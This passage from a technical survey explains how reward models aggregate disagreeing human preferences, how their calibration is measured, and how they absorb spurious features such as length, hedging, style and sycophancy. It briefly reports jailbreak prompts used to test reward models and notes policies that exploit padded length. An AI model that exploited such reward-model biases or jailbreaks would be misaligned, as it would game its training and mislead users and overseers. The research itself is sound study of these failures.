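Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally large groups of users. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short ones at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. Yet medium summaries have the highest Borda count, because two of the three groups prefer them to long ones and two prefer them to short ones. They win only about 50.3%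 of comparisons at s = 1, but a policy trained hard enough would write medium summaries almost exclusively.

A Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose again that 60 of 100 labelers prefer the correct answer about antibiotics, A, to the confident wrong one, B. Now add a rewording of B that everyone finds slightly worse. A beats both versions 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.60. B beats A 40% of the time and its own rewording 100% of the time, so its count is 0.70. The fit now ranks B first, although no one has changed their mind about A or B. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, which produce many variants of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but a developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

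The order of two answers can depend on how often an unrelated third answer appears in the data. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two answers are almost tied, and raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses their order. This would happen even with infinitely many labels.

Developers who replace each split with the majority's choice get another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats by majority. In the antibiotics example, it would keep A on top, since A beats both versions of B. In the student-aid example, it would still choose A over B.

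Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, so a model may fit some comparisons at the expense of others. It can then fail to meet even the most basic guarantee, that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the model ranks it higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen in reward models that train only a final linear layer on top of fixed features.

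### Distortion: how much average utility training can lose

In the student-aid case, the best answer has an average utility of 0.92 and the chosen one 0.80, a ratio of 1.15. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad this ratio can get. They define the distortion of a training method as

the worst case, over all populations, of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the trained policy)

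A distortion of 1 would be perfect. The paper assumes that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with sharpness s.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 1% of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 99% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.0043. At s = 4.6, the small group picks the special answer 99% of the time, and the large group slightly favors the others. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.010, against 0.0043 for the rest, but the data don't show which answer it is. If there are many answers, a guess will almost certainly miss it.

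The underlying reason is the shape of the logistic function. Someone who cares enormously can't choose an answer more than 100% of the time, so strong preferences count for less than they should. With one comparison per person, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(s) = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is close to 1 when s is small and close to s/2 when s is large. At s = 4.6, where people pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, it is 2.34.

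Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It uses a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, rather than one that scores each answer separately. It then looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half the time against any other policy's. If a majority prefers one answer to every alternative, the policy always gives that answer. If three answers beat one another in a cycle by equal majorities, the policy gives each a third of the time.

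| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model, then reinforcement learning | at most D(s)², and at least about s when s is large | can grow exponentially with s |
| Nash learning | D(s) | D(s) |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least D(s) | at least D(s) |

At s = 4.6, D(s)² is about 5.5. The exponential losses in the right-hand column arise when the comparison data differ from what the policy can write. For example, if almost all comparisons involve an answer C that the starting policy hardly ever produces, the reward model fits those comparisons well and the direct comparison between A and B badly. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to C, so it has to choose between A and B, where the scores are least reliable. If the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues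 leave open how much better standard training does when the comparisons come from the starting policy itself, as they often do.

These are all worst cases, and the method with the best worst case won't necessarily do best in a particular case. In the student-aid case, if users always choose the better answer, 80% prefer A, so Nash learning also picks A.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

A reward model can represent disagreement by keeping more than one number per answer, as Zhang and colleagues do. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar method and used it to detect hidden context. They computed r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers account for. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The drop shows that something other than the answers influenced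 the labels, even though the training data didn't identify the two sets of instructions.

They then looked at jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. For a model that predicted a distribution, the figure was 32% when the researchers compared averages, but 13% when they compared the bottom 1% of each distribution. With the second method, accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The benefit thus came from comparing the distributions cautiously. In the student-aid case, applying the same caution to the true utilities would favor B, whose worst value is 0.9, over A, whose worst value is 0. It would also let a very small group veto any answer it strongly disliked.

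The main drawback is the need for extra data, since comparisons alone don't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. To set the scale, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses two yes-or-no labels per answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If an answer clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, its mean is at the high bar and its standard deviation is the distance between the two bars. In one comparison on MultiPref, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 80.4%, but accuracy on a second benchmark fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The extra labels came from a strong language model, so part of the gain may reflect that model's judgement.

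A mean and a standard deviation can also be the same for two opposed groups as for a wide spread of mild opinions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that people's ratings of the same answer often form clusters or gather at opposite extremes. Its model can predict distributions with several peaks, and it did so more often for answers on which people disagreed more.

A developer still has to decide how to use the distribution, however good it is. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a method can take account of diversity and still train the policy towards one of several acceptable answers. Calibration, meaning whether the predicted probabilities match the actual splits, is a separate question.

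### Giving different people different answers

If the college chatbot knew which users had low incomes, it could show B to them and A to everyone else. All users would then get the answer they value at 1.0, so the average would be 1.0, which no single answer can reach.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extended Nash learning in this direction. Its method takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and learns one policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. Each group's benchmark is the best single mixture of answers for that group. The method approaches the limit D(s) for every group at once and needs only one comparison per person. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer and the KL limit allows it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

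This is difficult because groups overlap. A 30-year-old parent who works from home belongs to three groups but gets only one answer. Training separately on every combination of groups would leave very little data for each, whereas the number of comparisons this method needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

The researchers tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 for serving coffees at random. Ordinary Nash learning, which learns what the whole population likes, therefore served some groups worse than random choice did. The experiment was exploratory, since the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings.

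The method requires each user's group memberships during both training and use, and it can protect only the groups that someone has listed. A finer-grained alternative is to train a separate reward model for each person. Shirali and colleagues note that this takes a lot of compute and storage, and that few people supply enough comparisons to train a model from scratch. According to Halpern and colleagues, most methods therefore adjust a shared model for each user, using a few numbers estimated from a handful of that user's choices. Benchmarks for these personalized models also have problems.

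Personalization is also wrong for some requests. A user who likes confident medical advice should still hear that antibiotics don't cure colds. Halpern and colleagues add that tailoring answers to each user may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. And if a labeler had no stable preference, a personal model will learn noise.

### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

Any single policy has to settle disagreements somehow, so a developer can also choose the rule openly. One option is Nash learning, which has the best worst-case guarantee and can represent majority cycles, which scores can't. But training is more complicated, with the policy competing against versions of itself, and it no longer produces a score for how good a single answer is. Near-duplicates can still affect the result, although exact copies can't.

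Borda count may also give people a reason to answer dishonestly. A labeler who likes B best and sees A as its main rival can lower A's win rate by saying that A is worse than every other answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and follows that person's ranking. No one can gain by lying, because a person's ranking matters only when it decides the outcome alone. In the student-aid case, this rule would choose A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Its average utility would be 0.82, slightly better than always choosing A but well below the 0.92 from always choosing B.

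### Is average utility the right standard?

Distortion uses average utility as its standard. Another standard, max-min, chooses the answer that leaves the worst-off group as well off as possible. Shirali and colleagues argue that only a weighted average makes sense for a single policy trained on preferences, and that weighting people equally is the natural choice.

The student-aid case shows why. The worst-off group gets 0 under A and 0.9 under B, so max-min chooses B. Adding 5 to the low-income users' utilities for both answers doesn't change their choices, so no comparison could reveal the addition. But the lowest value is then 1.0 under A and 0.9 under B, so max-min switches to A. The average still favors B by 0.12, because adding 5 raises both averages equally.

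The argument is weaker than it looks, because averages have a similar problem with scale. If a group's utilities double while its members become half as sharp in their choices, the comparisons don't change either, but the group counts for twice as much in the average. Assuming the same s for everyone rules this out, though a group that labels carelessly would then appear to have weaker preferences. Requiring all utilities to lie on a common scale also rules it out. Both are assumptions about how to compare one person's gains with another's.

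An average also doesn't show how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first answer, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Such a standard can't be applied reliably with one comparison per person, because a population that doesn't care and one divided equally between strong opposing preferences both produce a 50–50 split. Two comparisons per person are enough under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences vary.

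Strong preferences don't always deserve more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that average utility rightly gives weight to the students who need the grant, but that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous in other cases. Gölz and colleagues consider high average utility necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population.

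## Do a reward model's scores express the right confidence?

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin between two answers' scores gives the probability that people will choose the higher-scored one. A margin of 0.41 predicts that they will choose it 60% of the time, and a margin of 2.2 predicts 90%. A single score doesn't correspond to a probability, because only the margins matter in training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, developers who want to block unsafe answers or pass doubtful ones to a stronger model therefore need an extra step that converts scores into probabilities.

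### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test pairs into bins by predicted probability, for instance 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on. In each bin, they compare the average prediction with the share of pairs that the reward model got right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in the bin / all pairs) × |average prediction − share correct|

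Suppose a reward model predicts 0.9 for 100 pairs and gets 75 of them right, and predicts 0.6 for another 100 and gets 60 right. Then

ECE = (100/200) × |0.9 − 0.75| + (100/200) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.075

All of the error comes from the first group, where the reward model is overconfident.

An ECE of zero doesn't prove that the predictions are useful. This reward model is right on 135 of 200 pairs, or 67.5%. If it predicted 0.675 for every pair, its ECE would be zero, but its predictions would no longer show which pairs are doubtful. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn about this weakness and also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. The Brier score is 0.225 for the original predictions, 0.219 for the constant 0.675, and 0.214 for a model that predicts 0.75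 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. The last two both have an ECE of zero, but the one that separates the groups has the better Brier score. A drawback of the Brier score is that it usually stays above zero even when calibration is perfect.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) illustrates this with weather forecasts. If a forecaster's daily forecasts give a 30% chance of rain in two seasons, and it rains on 20% of those days in one season and 40% in the other, the forecasts look perfect when pooled. Similarly, a reward model could be underconfident about cooking and overconfident about medicine and still have a low ECE. The ECE also depends on the number of bins.

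### Four things called calibration

Researchers compare scores with at least four different references and call the result calibration each time.

| Reference | What a value of 0.9 should mean |
|---|---|
| A correct label | Verdicts with this confidence agree with the label 90% of the time |
| The annotators' split | 90% of people prefer this answer to the other one |
| The policy's own answers | This answer scores higher than 90% of what the policy writes for the prompt |
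| Eventual success | A solution with this score turns out to be correct 90% of the time |

A reward model can be perfectly calibrated against majority labels and still be far off about the share of people who prefer each answer. Suppose 100 questions each divide people 60–40, like the one about antibiotics, and a reward model predicts 0.95 for its preferred answer every time. If that answer is the majority's choice on 95 of the questions, the ECE against majority labels is zero. But on each of those 95 questions, only 60% of people choose the answer, so 0.95 overestimates their share by 0.35. A prediction of 0.6 would match the share, but it would be underconfident by 0.35 as a prediction of the majority label. The developer has to decide whether a margin should express the share of people who prefer an answer or the probability that the majority prefers it.

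Checking a reward model's predictions against the split in people's preferences requires many annotators per pair, whatever the reasons for their disagreement. If the population is divided 60–40 and four people label a pair, all four choose the same response about 16% of the time. In those cases, even a perfect prediction appears to be off by 40 or 60 percentage points.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) draw 100 reference answers to each prompt from the starting policy and replace an answer's score with the share of those 100 that it outscores, counting ties as half. With that many samples, the estimated share is within 0.14 of the true share at least 95% of the time. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves this share unchanged, so the scores 0, 1, 2, 10 and 0, 1, 9, 10 from the earlier four-answer example become identical. This removes the wrong margin,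 but it also removes the information that the fourth answer is much better than the third.

To show that an ordinary reward model was miscalibrated in this sense, Balashankar and colleagues plotted its scores against their ranks for 10 prompts with 100 answers each. For most prompts, the points were far from a straight line. This means the scores weren't evenly spread, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't require them to be, and the test involved no human judgements. The rank-based reward did work well in training. On helpfulness and harmlessness, policies trained with it beat the starting policy more often than policies from rival methods did at the same KL divergence, and on summarization they did about as well. A larger reward model, which agreed with human labels about 77% of the time, judged these comparisons.

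### Are accurate reward models also well calibrated?

Thies and colleagues tested this on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives a reward model four answers to each prompt, usually with one correct. They evaluated the Bradley–Terry models on its public leaderboard and left out a category of prompts with several correct answers. To turn four scores into probabilities, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options:

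P(answer i is best) = exp(r(i)) / sum of exp(r(j)) over the four answers

Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for detecting answers that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact, checkable constraints. The researchers suggest that confidence predicts correctness less well in the last two because a small slip can make the whole answer wrong.

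The formula printed in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the scores, without taking exponentials. If the experiment did the same, its probabilities depended on the scores' arbitrary zero point. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 1 would give the first answer a 40% chance of being best, but adding 5 to all four would reduce this to 28%. With exponentials, the chance is 48% in both cases.

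Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration when a model has to pick the best of several answers. In an example from Thies and colleagues, all six orderings of three answers are equally likely. A model gives probability 1/3 to one ordering, 1/3 to its reverse and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly predicts 50–50 for every pair, but it gives the answer ranked second in both of the 1/3 orderings only a 1/6 chance of being best, when the true chance is 1/3.

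*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with the probabilities a language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9 when it rates an answer. The predicted chance that people prefer A to B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. A second version also uses labels for absolute quality to train the model to rate bad answers 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9. The researchers measured calibration on the original RewardBench by grouping the ratings into these three levels and comparing them with labels verified by a language model and by people.

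| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, the baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Ordinal reward model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Ordinal reward model with quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

Accuracy also rose, which by itself reduces an overconfident model's ECE. If all three models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence would equal accuracy plus ECE, or about 96%, 92% and 96%. The best model would then have been about as confident as the baseline but right more often. The baseline was also a general-purpose language model, so the table doesn't show that ordinal scores are better calibrated than Bradley–Terry scores.

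Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, tested a weaker property. They trained reward models on users' reactions in real conversations and used the margin between two answers' scores as the confidence. They converted the margin to a probability with Platt scaling, σ(a × margin + b), fitting a and b on half of the test pairs and checking the result on the other half. Larger margins went with fewer mistakes. But the fitting step would have corrected raw margins that were all three times too large, so the test doesn't show that the raw margins were the right size.

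### Process reward models overestimate success

A half-finished solution has no correct label yet, so Park and colleagues define the target for its score as the probability that a particular policy, continuing from that point, will reach the right answer. They estimate this by having the policy finish the solution many times and counting the successes. They compared these estimates with the scores of a leading process reward model on mathematics problems from MATH500 and the harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. The table shows results for four of the six policies they tested.

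| Policy | MATH500: solved in one attempt | MATH500: ECE | AIME: solved in one attempt | AIME: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.237 | 3% | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.098 | 9% | 0.355 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.110 | 14% | 0.508 |

Most of the errors were overestimates. On MATH500, they were largest for the weakest policy. The process reward model's input includes the problem and the steps so far, but not which policy will continue. The same promising start might lead to a correct answer most of the time with Qwen-2.5-7B but rarely with Llama-3.2-1B, in which case a single score can't be right for both.

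The paper describes overestimation as generally worse for weaker policies, but on AIME the ECE is higher for stronger ones. This may be because stronger policies write more convincing steps on problems they still usually get wrong. AIME also differs from the reward model's training data, so distribution shift may contribute to the error.

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues replaced the reward model's output layer with one that predicts several percentiles of the success probability, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th. They trained it on estimated success rates for 500 questions. This lowered the ECE for all six policies on both problem sets, for example from 0.279 to 0.094 for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500. For the same policy on AIME, the ECE fell to 0.004. But that policy solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a model that always predicted failure would have about the same ECE.

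### Matching the split with several reward functions

A reward model that gives each answer one score can't reproduce every pattern of disagreement. In the earlier cycle, with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Equal scores predict 50% for each pair, which is 17 percentage points too low. Raising A's score would improve the prediction for A against B but worsen the one for C against A.

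Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use an ensemble instead, meaning several reward functions with weights that add up to one. The ensemble's predicted share for A over B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher. It is pairwise calibrated if this share equals the annotators' share for every pair. In the example, three functions with a weight of 1/3 each, one for each annotator's ranking, match all three splits exactly. The error is

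average over pairs of (ensemble's share − annotators' share)²

Unlike ECE, this compares the shares pair by pair, so an overestimate on one pair can't cancel an underestimate on another.

An ensemble with one function for every annotator would always be perfectly calibrated, but it would be huge, and no one observes any annotator's complete preferences. The researchers prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in reasonable (polynomial) time, even for a single prompt with all the splits known. Approximate calibration requires far fewer functions. If we could draw k annotators at random and use their reward functions, the expected error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. The researchers also prove that removing functions with extreme views need not reduce calibration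 much.

In practice, the ensembles were trained by adding reward models one at a time and fitting each to the errors that remained. They had a lower error than the best possible single reward function. But this comparison treats a single function as predicting that 100% of people will choose the answer it scores higher. It therefore doesn't show that ensembles are better than a single function's Bradley–Terry probabilities at predicting how people's choices split.

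A developer can train one policy on each reward function and then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random for each request. Picking at random preserves the split among the functions, which is a problem when some of them are wrong. If functions with a total weight of 0.4 favor the wrong answer to a question about antibiotics, about 40% of users who ask it will get bad advice.

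### Does anything matter besides the ranking?

One could object that calibration is unimportant as long as the better answer gets the higher score. For best-of-n with a fixed n, this is correct, and Park and colleagues say so themselves. But it no longer holds if the scores also determine how many answers to draw. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed to get at least one correct answer with probability C is

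n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99, this gives 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. If the reward model predicts 0.5 when p is actually 0.1, the policy gets 7 attempts, and its chance of at least one success is only 52%.

Park and colleagues found a similar effect with Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500. Best-of-64 solved 47.6% of the problems. When the original scores set the number of attempts, the policy made about one attempt per problem and solved 22.8%. With the corrected scores, it used 64% of the full budget and solved 46.2%.

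Calibration also matters in training with a KL penalty. At β = 1 and with even starting odds, a margin of 3 instead of 1 makes the trained policy write A 95% of the time instead of 73%. Tripling β would undo this if all margins were three times too large. But if only the margins on medical questions are too large, tripling β corrects the training on those questions and makes it too weak on all others.

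Even perfectly calibrated margins don't guarantee that a policy reproduces people's preferences. A 60–40 split in favor of response A corresponds to a margin of 0.41. At β = 1, the policy writes A 60% of the time, but at β = 0.1 it does so 98% of the time. Calibration does ensure that a narrow majority has less influence on training than a broad one.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that judge whether a coding agent has fixed a software problem. The reward model reads the whole attempt and outputs YES or NO, and the score is the probability of YES relative to NO. Two of their reward models gave similar improvements, 4.7% and 4.5%, when used to choose the best of several attempts. In reinforcement learning, one led to steady progress, while training with the other collapsed. The model that led to steady progress had about a third of the other's calibration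 error. It was also better at ranking successful attempts above failed ones in general, with an AUC 0.095 higher, so calibration may not explain the difference.

A second comparison has the same problem. A policy trained with a poorly calibrated reward model solved 15.0% of the tasks in Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, compared with 31.3% for one trained with the researchers' final reward model. But the poorly calibrated model was trained on only 5,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 for the final one.

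Calibration can get much worse while ranking gets only slightly worse. Shum and colleagues showed this more clearly when they kept the amount of training data fixed and changed the ratio of successful to failed attempts from 2:1 to 1:8. The ECE on one policy's attempts rose from 0.080 to 0.349, but the AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778. The success rate when choosing the best of 32 attempts fell from 62.0% to 60.2%, so a developer who looked only at that rate would hardly notice the problem with calibration. Calibration probably worsened because only 11% of the attempts in the 1:8 data succeeded, whereas this policy succeeds about 52% of the time, so the reward model learned to predict failure too often.

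Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why calibration affects training. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the policy by

score × g

where g is the direction that makes this attempt more likely. Ideally, training would use 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one instead of the score. Suppose attempts with a score of 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time. On average, training then reinforces them 1.5 times as strongly as it should. The paper concludes that miscalibration biases the updates and that with perfect calibration the bias disappears.

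The second half of this conclusion needs another assumption. Calibration removes the bias only if, among attempts with the same score, success is unrelated to the direction g. A reward model that gives good and bad attempts the same score generally violates this condition. For example, suppose half of all attempts succeed and the reward model scores every attempt 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, but the updates average to zero and the policy learns nothing, whereas the ideal updates would make successful attempts more common.

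## Does it reward quality, or something that merely accompanies quality?

Suppose the longer of two answers is the better one in 70% of preference pairs. A reward model that only counts words, and always gives the longer answer a 70% chance of being better, is perfectly calibrated on such pairs. But it still scores the longer answer 0.85 higher when the extra words are padding. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 4,800, whether or not that answer is better.

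### What makes a feature spurious

Lamparth and colleagues turn the idea of a spurious feature, one that accompanies quality without adding to it, into a testable definition. They start from a list of measurable features, such as length, politeness and hedging (expressing uncertainty). A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to the true reward, on average, once the prompt and all the other features on the list are fixed:

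average reward given (prompt, other features, this feature) = average reward given (prompt, other features)

To test whether length itself makes an answer to the antibiotics question better, we would compare 50-word and 200-word answers that are equally correct, complete and clear. If the short and long answers are equally good on average, length is spurious.

The result depends on what is on the list. If completeness is missing, length stands in for it and counts as relevant. The result also depends on the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and answers used for the test, because extra words may improve a travel plan a lot but add nothing to the answer to a sum. The test only works if answers can differ in one feature while the others stay the same, which isn't always possible. For example, a three-word answer has little room for exclamation marks.

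Longer answers often contain more, so length is partly informative. Lamparth and colleagues say length contributes directly to quality by making an answer more comprehensive, but also goes along with hedging and flattery of the user. Their definition usually classes such mixed features as relevant. They accept that this misses some biases because they want to avoid false alarms.

A reward model trained on preference data learns to use length even when the shorter answer is better in some pairs. Suppose the model can identify the better answer from its content in half of all pairs. In the other half, predicting 50% gives an average loss of 0.69 per pair. If the longer answer is better in 70% of those pairs, predicting 70% for the longer one lowers the average loss to 0.61. More data of the same kind would only make the 70% estimate more precise, but a reward model that got better at judging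 content would rely less on length.

### Longer answers with the same result

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models for this and other biases. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model, from 2023, built on the small language model DeBERTa.

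To test for length bias, the researchers used grade-school math problems, where a solution can get longer without its result changing. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). They then told the same model to lengthen the correct solution while keeping its result, which produced versions averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version.

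| Reward model | Picks the short correct solution | Picks the lengthened correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa did not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions at normal length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long text rather than mathematical skill. The four newer models favored shorter text. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this introduced the opposite bias. A reader might reasonably prefer a 171-word solution to a 477-word one when both are correct, but not a short wrong solution to a long correct one. The rewriting may have introduced some mistakes, which would justify part of the penalty, but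 it would need to have introduced mistakes into a great many solutions to explain the 25-percentage-point drop for the Allen Institute's model.

On another test, RewardBench 2, the same four models tended to give longer answers higher scores. The rank correlation between score and length was between 0.27 and 0.47 for them, and 0.61 for DeBERTa. A positive correlation doesn't prove that a reward model favors length, because these figures pool good and bad answers to many different prompts. Some of the longer answers may deserve their higher scores, so pushing the correlation to zero could create a bias against length. The math test is more informative because it changes the length and holds the result fixed.

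### Hedging, position and style

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank the four combinations like this:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

Hedging is a drawback in a correct answer but helps in a wrong one, because it warns the reader. Most of the reward models penalized it in both cases. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On multiple-choice math questions, the leaderboard's top model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time, and when both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged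 one higher less than 1% of the time. The one exception came on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where the Allen Institute's model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

The reward models also responded to the position of the correct option in a list. In the multiple-choice version, the researchers placed the correct answer at each position from A to D. DeBERTa's accuracy on math questions had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions, compared with only 0.8 for the best Skywork model on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When the prompt instead listed the options in a sentence, the newer models tended to do better with the correct option first, and DeBERTa with it last. For the best Skywork model, the gap between first and last place was 24 points on math questions but zero on one of the other sets, so a low average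 can hide a large bias on one kind of question.

In the last test, the researchers checked whether reward models favor the style of particular language models. They treated an answer as resembling a model's style if that model would have been unusually likely to write it, compared with nine others. They calculated this resemblance for ten language models on 4,800 answers and correlated it with the reward models' scores. The average correlation was weak, around 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to answers in the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The highest corresponds to about 14% of the variation in the ranking of the scores.

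Fein and colleagues think this shows style contaminating the scores. The evidence is weaker than for length or hedging because they didn't hold the quality of the answers fixed, and answers that resemble a capable model's may be better. Quality probably isn't the whole explanation, since two reward models gave lower scores to the style of Gemma-2-9B, which is also a capable model. But only a test with the same content in different styles could separate the effects of style and quality.

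### Removing a direction from the activations

A reward model turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers, the activation vector h, and a small final layer turns h into the score. If a feature such as length moves h in roughly the same direction for every answer, a developer can delete that direction from h without retraining the model.

Fein and colleagues find the direction by averaging the activations for lengthened correct answers, subtracting the average for the short ones, and scaling the result to length one. Call it p. For each new answer, they then replace h with

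h − α × (p · h) × p

where p · h measures how far the activations extend in the direction p, and α = 1 removes that part completely. For example, suppose there are only two numbers, the first tracks length, and the final layer adds half the first to the whole of the second. A long answer with activations (3, 4) scores 5.5 and an equally good short one with (1, 4) scores 4.5. After removal, the vectors are both (0, 4), and both answers score 4.

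On the math problems, removal raised the accuracy of the Allen Institute's model on lengthened solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as its accuracy on short solutions. Removing a hedging direction brought the average penalty for hedging close to zero for all five reward models. They also became better at distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate hedging. On MMLU, the best Skywork model had almost always preferred direct answers. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer 65% of the time on questions it could answer itself and 34% on questions it got wrong.

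Removing the length or hedging direction hardly changed general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy was 70.1% before removal, 69.3% without the length direction and 70.1% without the hedging direction. In a best-of-64 test on math problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of this gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the four newer models changed by at most 0.2 points.

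Fully removing the confidence directions can also delete useful information. In a separate test, the researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence on the questions it could answer. For one Skywork model, full removal raised the correlation between preferring high confidence and being able to answer from 0.18 to 0.39. For the best Skywork model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing only half of each direction left it at 0.35.

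The method worked less well for some biases. When the researchers removed a direction for agreeing with the user (sycophancy), most of the reward models also became less likely to back users who were right. Fein and colleagues put style in the same group because it is entangled with content, but their evidence for this is indirect. They trained a simple linear classifier to recognize each feature from the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another. The first classifier was nearly perfect for length on the four newer models, but much less accurate for style, with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.85. However, removing one direction brought the second classifier close to chance for style too, at 0.53 to 0.62. The test therefore shows that style is harder to detect with a single direction, but not that removing a direction would fail to reduce style's influence on the scores.

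### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

A repair can succeed on the feature it targets and still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using the best Skywork model as the reward and subtracting a penalty for length:

score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

A token is a word or part of a word. They ran the training four times for each of three settings of λ.

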